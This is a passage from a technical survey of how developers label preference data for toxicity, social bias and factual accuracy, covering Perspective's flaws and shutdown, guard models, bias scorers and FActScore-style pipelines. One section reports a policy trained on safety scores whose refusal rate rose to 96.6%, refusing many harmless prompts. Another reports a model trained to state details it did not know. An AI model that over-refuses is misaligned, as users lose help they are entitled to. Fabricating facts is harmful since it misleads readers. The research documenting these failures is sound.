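Toxicity fell faster during training with a reward for each sentence than with a single reward for the whole text. Wu and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a larger language model gives the text a higher probability. Perplexity was 9.58 for the untrained GPT-2, 9.77 with sentence rewards and 11.75 with the single reward. Two earlier methods, GeDi and DExperts, steer word choice during generation without retraining the model. They reduced toxicity only to 0.154 and 0.136, compared with 0.081 for sentence rewards, and raised perplexity to between 22 and 25.

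The experiment limited continuations to 48 tokens. Its prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 openings of sentences chosen by their Perspective scores. Perspective was therefore used to select the prompts as well as to supply the rewards and grade the results.

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, added a second evaluator to the same kind of training. Perspective gave each complete text a reward of 1 − P(y), and a language model marked the toxic passages, which changed the reward for those words. Both the combination and the language model's rewards alone reduced toxicity more than Perspective's reward alone did, even though toxicity was measured with Perspective. This suggests that rewards that show where the toxicity is can help train a policy more than an exact score for the whole text.

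### When refusals count as safe

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains nothing toxic, so a classifier should give it a low score. The mistake is made by a developer who then treats the lowest-scoring response as the best one. Better calibration or a more accurate classifier would not fix this.

In the Qwen Team's first training run, the policy's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If that rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the policy refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones, even assuming it refused every harmful one. When the policy reasoned before answering, its refusal rate also rose, from 6.5% to 95.2%. The reward may have increased refusals further by treating controversial text as unsafe, which left the policy with fewer acceptable answers.

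Standard benchmarks showed little sign of these refusals. The first policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%, and its scores in mathematics, coding and science changed by less than a point. Few questions in such tests look dangerous, so a policy can do well on them and still refuse requests from many users. A team that trains on safety scores has to measure refusals separately, on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

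The second run, which used a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, also kept refusals low, at 6.2%, when the policy reasoned first. In that mode, however, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. The penalty also depends on recognising refusals correctly. On one test set, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard found 98% of refusals, but about one in six of the responses it identified as refusals were not refusals. The penalty would therefore also lower the reward for some useful answers.

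A developer who labels pairs can avoid the problem before training starts by applying a simple rule to WildGuard's three verdicts. If the request is harmless and only one of two safe responses is a refusal, the rule prefers the other response. If the request is harmful, it prefers a refusal to any harmful response. The rule fails when WildGuard misclassifies a harmless request as harmful, because it then rewards the policy for refusing.

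### False alarms on identity words and dialect

Early versions of Perspective gave some sentences higher toxicity scores just because they named a group of people. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that Perspective scored "I am a man" at 0.20 and "I am a woman" at 0.42 in August 2017, and that the service had improved greatly by 2020. Identity words appear often in abusive comments, so a classifier trained on these comments can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse.

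The best-known evidence on dialect comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). The paper trained classifiers on two collections of crowdworker-rated tweets and used word choice to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English or white-aligned English. In the first collection, the classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. In the second, it wrongly labelled 26.0% of non-abusive African American English tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of non-abusive white-aligned tweets.

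Sap and colleagues also compared phrases with the same meaning. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" 0.95, although speakers of African American English would not take offence at the second sentence. In a preference pair, the first sentence would be preferred because its score is 0.89 lower, and the soft-label formula with k = 5 would give it a 99% chance of being the better response. A margin would not exclude this pair, because it removes only pairs with similar scores.

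Part of the error comes from the raters. Sap and colleagues had new workers rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them the tweet's dialect or the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (not offensive to anyone) to 1 (offensive to someone), the average rating for African American English tweets fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers had either piece of information. A larger dataset collected with the same instructions would reduce random error but not this bias.

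These classifiers are now old, but more recent systems make similar mistakes. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters that screen prompts for image generators. One filter's false-alarm rate differed by 28 percentage points between harmless prompts in Chicano English and in standard American English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were also about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on mainstream English.

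In Chance and Chang's tests, WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur as a harmful request. No system agreed reliably with the communities' own judgements, and agreement was worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, each with definitions added to its prompt. WildGuard did poorly partly because its developers built it for conversations with chatbots, and these were standalone posts. A developer who uses it to score short informal responses risks similar errors.

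### Missed hate and other languages

Classifiers that react to particular words also miss hateful text that avoids them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. These are the results for Perspective:

| Test set | Harmless text flagged | Hateful or toxic text missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
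| Civil Comments (long, explicit) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain (short, explicit) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.70 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (mostly implicit) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen (implicit, machine-written) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.83 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It is the more useful figure for preference pairs, where only the order matters. On ToxiGen, a safety filter with a fixed threshold would miss three-quarters of the hateful text, but comparing the scores of a hateful text and a harmless one would correctly identify the hateful one 83% of the time. Real pairs are likely to be harder, because two responses to one prompt share a subject and often much of their wording. The high figure on Civil Comments is weaker evidence than it appears, because Jigsaw organised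 the ratings for that dataset and the test therefore mostly measures how well Perspective reproduces the judgements of its own raters.

Guard models are far worse at detecting implicit hate in some languages than in English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs or profanity, and on harmless statements that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it. The table covers the two strongest systems in five of the languages.

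| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

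In Arabic, PolyGuard is stricter than Qwen3Guard but no better at telling hateful text from harmless text. It misses only 16% of the hateful statements, far fewer than Qwen3Guard, but it also flags 69% of the harmless ones, and the two models' AUCs are the same. Labels from either model for pairs of this kind in Arabic or romanised Hindi would be little better than chance. Individual native speakers who had labelled the same statements reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless text) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

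The guard models' developers designed them to judge requests to chatbots, and these statements were deliberately difficult, so error rates on ordinary responses should be lower. Even so, the gap between languages is a reason to treat average scores with caution. On the test set in 17 languages, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode has an F1 of 77.2 for Arabic and 78.4 for English, which would suggest almost equal performance.

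Baseline scores may also differ between languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless statements a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A constant difference of this kind cancels out when both responses in a pair are in the same language, but not when a developer applies one threshold to every language or when one response is in the user's language and the other is in English.

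### What depended on Perspective

Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' survey, 83 compared Perspective with other systems, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. The other 18 were critiques. Filtering training data with Perspective removes some harmless African American English along with the toxic text, as Xu and colleagues found in 2021. If the developer then evaluates the model with Perspective too, the evaluation will not measure this loss.

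Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676, although the text was the same. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

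The changes affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text, using scores from different dates. When the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the text, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Preference labels have the same weakness if a team adds to its dataset over time. The average score of the sentence endings in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.38 to 0.28 between 2020 and 2023. If a team compared a response scored in 2020 with one scored in 2023, the later one would have an average advantage of 0.10 from the date alone. That is as large as the margin in the worked example above, so it could turn a tie into a preference.

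After the closure, nobody will be able to check old scores this way. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will remain as a fixed reference. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to raters.

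### What a team has to redo

The most urgent task is to rescore existing data while the service is still running. A team should submit every response in its preference dataset, including rejected ones, in a single pass, and save the raw scores, the date and the settings. Long responses need splitting into pieces of under 500 characters. At the standard limit of one query per second, a team can score about 86,000 pieces a day, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for higher limits in February. Teams with more data should start with pairs whose responses they scored on different dates, since those labels are the most doubtful.

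As a replacement, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers, because a team can keep a copy and repeat its measurements years later. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its name stays the same when the underlying model changes, so silent retraining could be a problem again. A team that uses a guard model has to save the exact policy text and prompt with the labels, because a change in wording can alter the scores as much as a new version of the model.

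The new classifier's scores will not be on Perspective's scale, so the team has to use responses from the current policy to reset any threshold (such as 0.5), margin (such as 0.1) or weight chosen to balance toxicity against helpfulness. The team should then relabel the whole dataset, because if it relabels only the new pairs, the reward model will learn from two definitions of toxicity.

Comparing the old labels with the new ones shows where the two classifiers disagree, but not which is right. People have to judge a sample of the pairs whose labels changed. The sample should include dialects, identity words, refusals and every language the policy is used in. If many labels have changed, the team should retrain its reward model, or repeat DPO if it trained on the pairs directly. A pipeline that called Perspective for rewards during training will stop working and needs a new reward before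 the next run.

A team cannot tell whether a policy has improved by comparing a published Perspective score from 2024 with a guard model's score from 2027, so it has to run the old policy again and grade both versions with the new tool. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise a calibrated open-weight classifier. This should not be the classifier that labelled the training pairs, or one that makes nearly the same mistakes. A team that labels with Qwen3Guard would learn less from grading with MD-Judge than from grading with a sufficiently accurate model that agrees with Qwen3Guard less often.

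## Scoring social bias

Social bias means stereotyping people or treating them unequally because of their gender, race, religion or other group membership. A labeller can usually spot an insult by reading one response, but social bias is harder to detect that way. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to ask for a salary of $80,000 and an equally qualified man to ask for $95,000. Both answers are polite and sensible, so a labeller would see the bias only by comparing them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which studied how ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's first name, warns that such differences could reinforce stereotypes overall even if no single user notices them.

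The salary advice is an example of unequal treatment across matched prompts, which are alike except for the group they name. Stereotyping can occur within one response, for instance when a model fills a blank about a nurse with "she" because nurses are usually women. A model can also be one-sided on a contested question, for example by writing a confident essay supporting gun control and a hesitant one opposing it. An evaluator needs both essays to detect this, and its developer has to decide which questions count as contested. The training experiments described below cover stereotypes and unequal treatment but not one-sidedness.

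### Regard and stereotype classifiers

Regard is the impression a text gives of the group it describes. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* because sentiment, the general tone of a text, can be the opposite. Their example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard.

Researchers built a regard classifier by first having language models finish sentences such as "The woman worked as". Three annotators rated each sentence, with the group's name replaced by XYZ so that it would not influence them. The researchers then trained BERT, a small text model, on 212 of the sentences to predict negative, neutral or positive regard. It was right about 79% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020) tried the classifier on another model's text and found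 a correlation of 0.66 with annotators' majority labels.

A developer can label a pair by preferring the response with the lower probability of negative regard. Training on these labels pushes the policy to describe any group favourably, but the labels don't measure differences between groups. Sheng and colleagues needed 500 texts per group in each setting to show that GPT-2 described some groups more negatively than others.

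A stereotype classifier scores how likely a sentence is to express a generalisation about a group, and the response with the lower score is labelled as preferred. *StereoDetect* (2025) tested two earlier public classifiers, one of which marks "Humans eat food" as a stereotype. Their average F1 scores across the classes were 0.44 and 0.63, compared with 0.95 for a new classifier. The new classifier's training data came from the same dataset as the test data, so its lead would probably shrink on other text.

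Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) built a graded bias scorer in *BiasGRPO*. They made 9,000 sets of four sentences, and three commercial language models took turns choosing the most and least biased sentence in each set. They used a statistical method to turn these choices into scores between 0 and 1, then trained a small RoBERTa model to predict the scores. This avoids asking annotators to assign numerical scores themselves.

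The scorer had a rank correlation of 0.47 with Perspective's identity-attack score, while five other scorers ranged from 0.38 down to −0.18, the figure for Detoxify. Detoxify's negative correlation is odd because it was trained on data from Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. It may reflect an error in the comparison, such as scores running in opposite directions.

### LLM judges and identity swaps

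An LLM judge can apply a written rubric to a whole response. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, had three judges score responses from 0 to 4 on four questions: whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether the response assumes the same ability, whether the tone is the same, and whether it avoids irrelevant remarks about the group. Advice that relied on a stereotype could score at most 1 on the first question. The researchers used the scores only for evaluation, but a developer could label the higher-scoring of two responses as preferred. However, the judge sees only one response, so it has to guess what the model would have written for someone in the other group.

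Identity-swap scoring replaces that guess with a comparison. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, used it to make preference pairs in four steps:

1. A teacher model answers a medical question that gives no patient demographics.
2. The teacher adds a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to the question.
3. The model being trained answers this version twice.
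4. An embedding model, which represents meaning as numbers, compares both answers with the teacher's, and the closer one wins.

Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the winner isn't necessarily the fairer answer. Both candidates may be fair, in which case the label only records which one more closely resembles the teacher's answer.

A developer can also make the comparison with a reward model. Suppose a parent writes, "My ten-year-old daughter got a C in maths. How can I help her?" The policy gives two answers. The first mostly reassures the parent and suggests building the girl's confidence, and the second suggests finding and practising the topics she got wrong. A program changes "daughter" to "son" and "her" to "him" or "his", and the reward model scores each answer under both versions of the prompt.

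| | Reward, daughter prompt | Reward, son prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Answer 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Answer 1 scores 0.3 higher than Answer 2 on the daughter prompt but 0.3 lower on the average of the two prompts, because the reward model rates it highly only when the child is a girl. Shifting the reward model's zero point does not change the label. If every answer to the son prompt scored 0.5 higher, both averages would rise by 0.25 and Answer 2 would still lead by 0.3.

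Demir and colleagues used this average as a direct reward, which they called Reward Symmetrization, and pointed out a weakness. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 under the two prompts averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Subtracting a penalty for the gap would fix this, but the size of the gap depends on the two arbitrary zero points.

Their preferred method therefore compares whole sets of answers under the same prompt. In the maths example, it would take the policy's answers to the son prompt, rewrite them for a daughter, and score them under the daughter prompt alongside the policy's original answers to that prompt. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets' average rewards, and does the same under the son prompt.

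Identity swaps make sense only where the group shouldn't affect the answer. Demir and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,582 prompt pairs under a policy written with experts. The model classified 1,737 pairs as needing the same answer for both groups, 379 as needing different answers, and 466 as cases where either approach was reasonable. Errors in this sorting would carry over into every later label.

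### What training on bias labels has achieved

Few experiments have trained a language model on bias labels, and those described here used models of at most 14 billion parameters. *C2PO* (2025) notes that such methods often need expensive group annotations or hand-curated data.

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations that never mentioned people, which left it even-handed but unhelpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with their average. The reward came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained on general preferences. With this reward alone, the policy became more helpful, but the gap between groups grew on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

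The reward model was part of the cause. It scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher, on average, when the prompt named a white person instead of a black person, or a man instead of a woman. This constant difference doesn't affect GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But answers also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, so tailoring advice to the group increased the policy's reward.

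All four methods of reducing bias slowed the growth of the gap, but none stopped it. On prompts that did not involve people, the policies ended with about as much reward as the one trained only for helpfulness, which suggests they lost little helpfulness. However, the reward came from the same reward model used in training, and people did not rate the answers. A stronger setting of the preferred method lowered the reward. When the training data also included prompts where the group matters, the final DiscrimEval gap was as large as with ordinary training, although judges still rated the open-ended answers as less biased.

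Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of training Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. DPO used ready-made pairs of more and less biased responses. GRPO and the older reinforcement learning method PPO used the graded scorer as a reward.

| Measure | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD, prompts about groups | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
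| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions answered correctly | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| TruthfulQA, questions answered correctly | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

The first two rows measure toxicity, so they are only indirect evidence about bias. BBQ asks questions such as which of two people committed a crime, and in the ambiguous cases the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%, and even the best result in the table is below that. Sampling eight answers per prompt instead of four raised that result to 37.8%. Some of the sentences used to train the scorer came from BBQ. All three methods worsened the BBQ score on Llama 3.2.

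TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was the check for lost ability. The score rose by about one percentage point, or eight of the 817 questions, and multiple-choice results are weak evidence of whether open-ended answers remained useful.

In a third experiment from 2026, *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) compared persuasive messages on the same theme written for men and women, and for different ages. The DPO pairs contrasted the best and worst acceptable versions under several bias measures, with a minimum margin between them. On climate messages, the gender gap in formality fell from 0.071 to 0.007 and the gap in persuasive style from 0.83 to 0.76. On vaccination messages, with the same method, the formality gap rose from 0.035 to 0.045 and the style gap from 0.84 to 0.93. The score for how well messages suited their audience fell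 by less than 0.01 on both topics.

Earlier results were also mixed. In *BiasDPO*, Allam (2024) trained Phi-2 on about 1,100 pairs and raised its BBQ accuracy from 50% to 65%, but toxicity rose on prompts about race and religion. Poulain and colleagues used about 1,500 medical questions to reduce differences between patient groups in four models, with no major loss of accuracy on 500 biomedical questions. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports lower gender bias in three models after DPO on 8,000 dialogues.

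### Measures that disagree

A policy can improve on one measure of bias while getting worse on another. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, training only for helpfulness made the policy look less biased on BBQ, but its open-ended answers got worse on all four of the judges' questions. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared short tests of gender and occupation with realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories, and found no correspondence between the two across seven models. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, also got inconsistent results from story writing and multiple-choice questions. A developer who labels with one measure therefore has to test the policy with others, including some based on what its users ask it to do.

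Human annotators disagree too, and their instructions affect what they call biased. In *CoBia* (2025), annotators given the same judge's instructions agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.54 for one set of instructions and 0.55 for another), and they agreed more with the judge whose instructions they had. Another judge, based on IBM's Granite model, had a kappa of only 0.10 with the annotators. When annotators in *DyMT-ESB* (2026) reviewed cases where they had disagreed with an LLM judge, they accepted many of its labels after reading its reasons. They may have noticed something they had missed or been persuaded by a fluent explanation.

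*AccessEval* (2025) reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between LLM judges' and people's ratings of disability bias. But a judge's ratings can correlate well with people's even if it uses the scale differently. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people rated mild cases as more biased than the judge did, and serious cases as less biased. Soft labels based on that judge's scores would exaggerate how strongly people prefer one response to another.

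### Praise, silence and accurate statements

Positive stereotypes can pass as safe. One of Demir and colleagues' trained models described a female executive's job as promoting inclusion and added that women excel at it because they listen better and have more empathy. Its description of a male executive's job was mostly about strategy and risk. A regard classifier would probably rate the description of women as positive. The LLM judges detected the problem, and the lower-scoring of the two answers averaged about 27 out of 100.

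Bias labels can also reward a policy for changing the subject. Reddy and colleagues' GRPO model replied to a comment that there was "a jihadist in the WH" by saying it had a friend who used to be in the US Army. When asked to fill a blank with "he" or "she", it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues regard the second answer as desirable because the prompt forced a choice of gender, but a user could fairly call it a failure to follow instructions. As with refusals and toxicity, a scorer that measures only bias does not penalise an irrelevant answer.

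Avoiding the subject of race can make bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training on a task that asked it to match "black" and "white" with negative words. An unbiased model would choose "black" about half the time. Llama chose it 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% after, although the aligned model showed less bias when questions were explicitly about race. The paper's explanation is that the aligned model treated the words as colours, so its caution about race did not apply. The alignment training covered much more than bias, so this is only indirect evidence about bias labels.

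Accurate statements about groups are another source of wrong labels. Allam's dataset labels the answer "she. As nurses are usually women." as biased. The answer is wrong because the prompt doesn't reveal the nurse's gender, but the statement about nurses is true. A reward model trained on many such pairs might learn to penalise the statistic as well as the bad inference, just as toxicity classifiers learned to penalise identity words.

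Sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing ways of reducing bias may backfire when groups should be treated differently. Demir and colleagues saw something similar with their preferred method. Even when they applied it only to prompts that should get the same answer for every group, the resulting policy was less accurate than the policy trained only for helpfulness on questions that required different treatment.

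*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Results improved across ten models when they were asked to identify any such difference before deciding. A bias rubric could use the same order.

### One standard or several

A single definition of bias has practical advantages. Annotators agree more when they share instructions, and a reward model trained on conflicting definitions may learn none of them well. A single definition also makes it harder for a developer to pick whichever measure gives the latest model the best score.

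Definitions of fairness can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, trained models under three definitions. Demographic parity requires equal average predictions for each group, and equalised odds requires equal error rates. Their version of counterfactual fairness requires equal predictions for people who share a permitted attribute, such as age. They allow a small gap because perfect fairness is often unattainable. On US employment data, each model did best on the definition it was trained for, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

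*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) proposes another standard, that responses to each group's specific prompts should receive the same average reward. A model could ignore every identity word and still fail this standard, because different groups ask about different things. If the reward model learned only from preference pairs, its zero point is also arbitrary for each prompt, which makes averages over different prompts hard to compare.

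There is a stronger case for using several standards, each for the prompts it suits, than for using one. Cooking instructions should be the same for everyone, but medical advice may need to differ by sex, so applying one rule to both would produce wrong labels. A developer can keep some of the consistency of a single standard by writing one policy for sorting prompts and storing each bias score separately, so that changing a definition later doesn't require new annotations. The sorting still involves value judgements. Demir and colleagues plan to release their prompt pairs but not their full rubrics, because they don't want to present one view of when a person's group should affect the answer as the truth. Other teams therefore won't be able to repeat the scoring exactly or check how much the results depend on that view.

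## Scoring factual error

A labeller can often settle a question of fact by looking it up, which is rarely possible with toxicity or social bias. But a single response contains many factual claims. A one-paragraph biography may make 25, and labelling the whole text "inaccurate" would treat one wrong date the same as many fabricated claims. The standard scorers therefore assess each claim separately, like the reference-based evaluator described earlier.

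### One biography through the scorer

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of the musician Yo-Yo Ma, and the model writes: "Born in Paris in 1951, Yo-Yo Ma is a renowned flutist. He has won several Grammy Awards and has performed at the Sydney Opera House." (The example adapts one from Tian and colleagues.)

A language model first rewrites the text as atomic claims, each with one piece of information. A search program then finds passages that bear on each claim, for example in the Wikipedia article about the person the text describes. Finally, an entailment classifier judges whether the passages imply the claim. Developers also use such classifiers to check summaries against the original document.

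| Claim | Retrieved evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris | Born in Paris | Supported |
| Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 | Born in 1955 | Not supported |
| Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist | A cellist | Not supported |
| Yo-Yo Ma has won several Grammy Awards | Lists his Grammys | Supported |
| Yo-Yo Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | No mention | Not supported |

If S is the number of supported claims and T the total, the response's precision is

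P = S / T = 2 / 5 = 0.4

A second response with the right birth year would score 0.6 and win the pair. The last claim in the table is true, but the passages don't mention it, so it counts against the first response just as the wrong year does. Leaving it out would raise that response's score to 0.5. The scorer can therefore rank a response higher for omitting a true but poorly documented detail.

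### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore established this method in 2023. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compare it with two successors. FActScore's way of extracting claims suits biographies but does not carry over to other subjects. SAFE, from 2024, handles a wider range. It rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and removes claims irrelevant to the question.

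VeriScore, also from 2024, argued that this relevance check threw out many claims worth verifying, and omitted it. The method extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what each claim refers to, and checks the claim against web search results. Of the three methods, it applies to the widest range of prompts, but it gives full credit for true statements about things the user never asked about.

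Precision also ignores how much a response covers. FActScore can lower the score of responses with fewer than ten facts. SAFE and VeriScore add an estimate of recall,

R_K = min(1, S / K)

where K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R_K. With K at 20, the Yo-Yo Ma biography has a recall of 0.1 and an F1@20 of 0.16. K has no natural value. VeriScore uses the median number of claims in the responses under comparison, so adding another model to the comparison changes everyone's score. Amatya and colleagues found that this alone could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

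### Confidence in place of evidence

Where no good reference text exists, a developer can score claims using their model's own confidence. In the version that Tian and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a response into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question must be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also be answered with "basketball". The developer's model then answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the response's score is the average over its claims.

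This method cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. It can also give a wrong claim a high score when the model usually answers the question correctly. If 18 of the 20 answers are "the cello", the claim that Ma is a flutist scores 0.9, because the rule, as Tian and colleagues describe it, uses the size of the largest group whether or not the claim agrees with that group. The score therefore depends more on whether a response keeps to subjects the model usually gets right than on whether its claims are true.

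### FactTune

In 2023 Tian and colleagues used both scorers to label preference pairs, a method they called FactTune. Llama 1, an open model from Meta, wrote ten biographies of each of 296 people. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so the dataset could hold up to 296 × 45 = 13,320 pairs, less any ties. A second dataset of similar size covered 150 medical conditions. The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 with DPO. These are the results for Llama 2, where the first row is a model fine-tuned on sample answers without any preference labels:

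| Labels | Biographies: correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Medical answers: correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training on preference labels from FActScore reduced errors and increased the number of correct claims. Training on labels from model confidence removed almost as many errors from the biographies, but the model also wrote slightly fewer correct claims. On medical questions, training Llama 1 on the confidence labels raised the number of wrong claims from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

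FActScore supplied half of the labels and all of these grades, so Tian and colleagues asked people to check the Llama 1 results. The human checkers also found improvements. For biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% by the human count and from 67% to 92% by FActScore. For medical answers, it rose by 18 points by the human count and 27 by FActScore, which therefore overstated the gain by half.

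Training also made the sentences simpler and less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed the order of the person's life. The labels did not reward readability. When training started from Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF, the gains were smaller, from 75% to 83% on biographies with FActScore labels and from 64% to 68% on medical questions.

### FLAME and the problem of unfamiliar facts

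Every FactTune prompt asked for facts, but a general assistant also gets requests for which checking claims is pointless, such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first had a model pick out the instructions that call for facts. For those instructions, they added pairs in which the response with the highest share of supported claims was preferred to the one with the lowest. They dropped pairs whose responses differed much in helpfulness, and trained on the rest together with the usual helpfulness pairs.

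Llama 2 70B had a FActScore on biographies of 47.9% with FLAME and 42.3% with standard training. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so the model appeared to lose no helpfulness. Training on the factuality pairs alone, from the standard starting point, gave a similar FActScore of 47.1% but a win rate of 40.8%.

The factuality preference labels account for a small part of FLAME's lead on biographies. Before DPO, Lin and colleagues had also changed the fine-tuning data, replacing human answers to factual prompts with the model's own answers. With that change and ordinary helpfulness pairs, FActScore was already 46.3%, and the factuality pairs raised it by 1.6 points. The factuality pairs added more on two broader sets of factual prompts, 4.8 and 3.9 points.

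Lin and colleagues favoured the model's own answers because of a pilot study with a smaller Llama 2. They gave the model access to retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore on biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then built pairs in which these more accurate biographies were preferred to the ones it wrote unaided. After DPO on those pairs, the model scored 23.5% without the documents. It scored 41.6% when trained instead on pairs in which it wrote both responses unaided and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. Their explanation is that the first set of pairs taught the model to state details it did not know, so it made them up.

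The labels in the harmful dataset were mostly correct, in that the preferred response was usually the more accurate one. Correct labels are therefore not enough when the preferred response comes from a better-informed writer. In the earlier telephone example, a stronger model's answer with the right patent date could likewise train a weaker policy to give precise dates whether or not it has learned them.

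### Mask-DPO and F-DPO

A preference label covers the whole response, but the winner usually contains some errors and the loser some facts. If a biography with four true sentences and one false one beats a worse biography, ordinary DPO makes all five sentences more likely. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect and left the unhelpful ones out of the loss:

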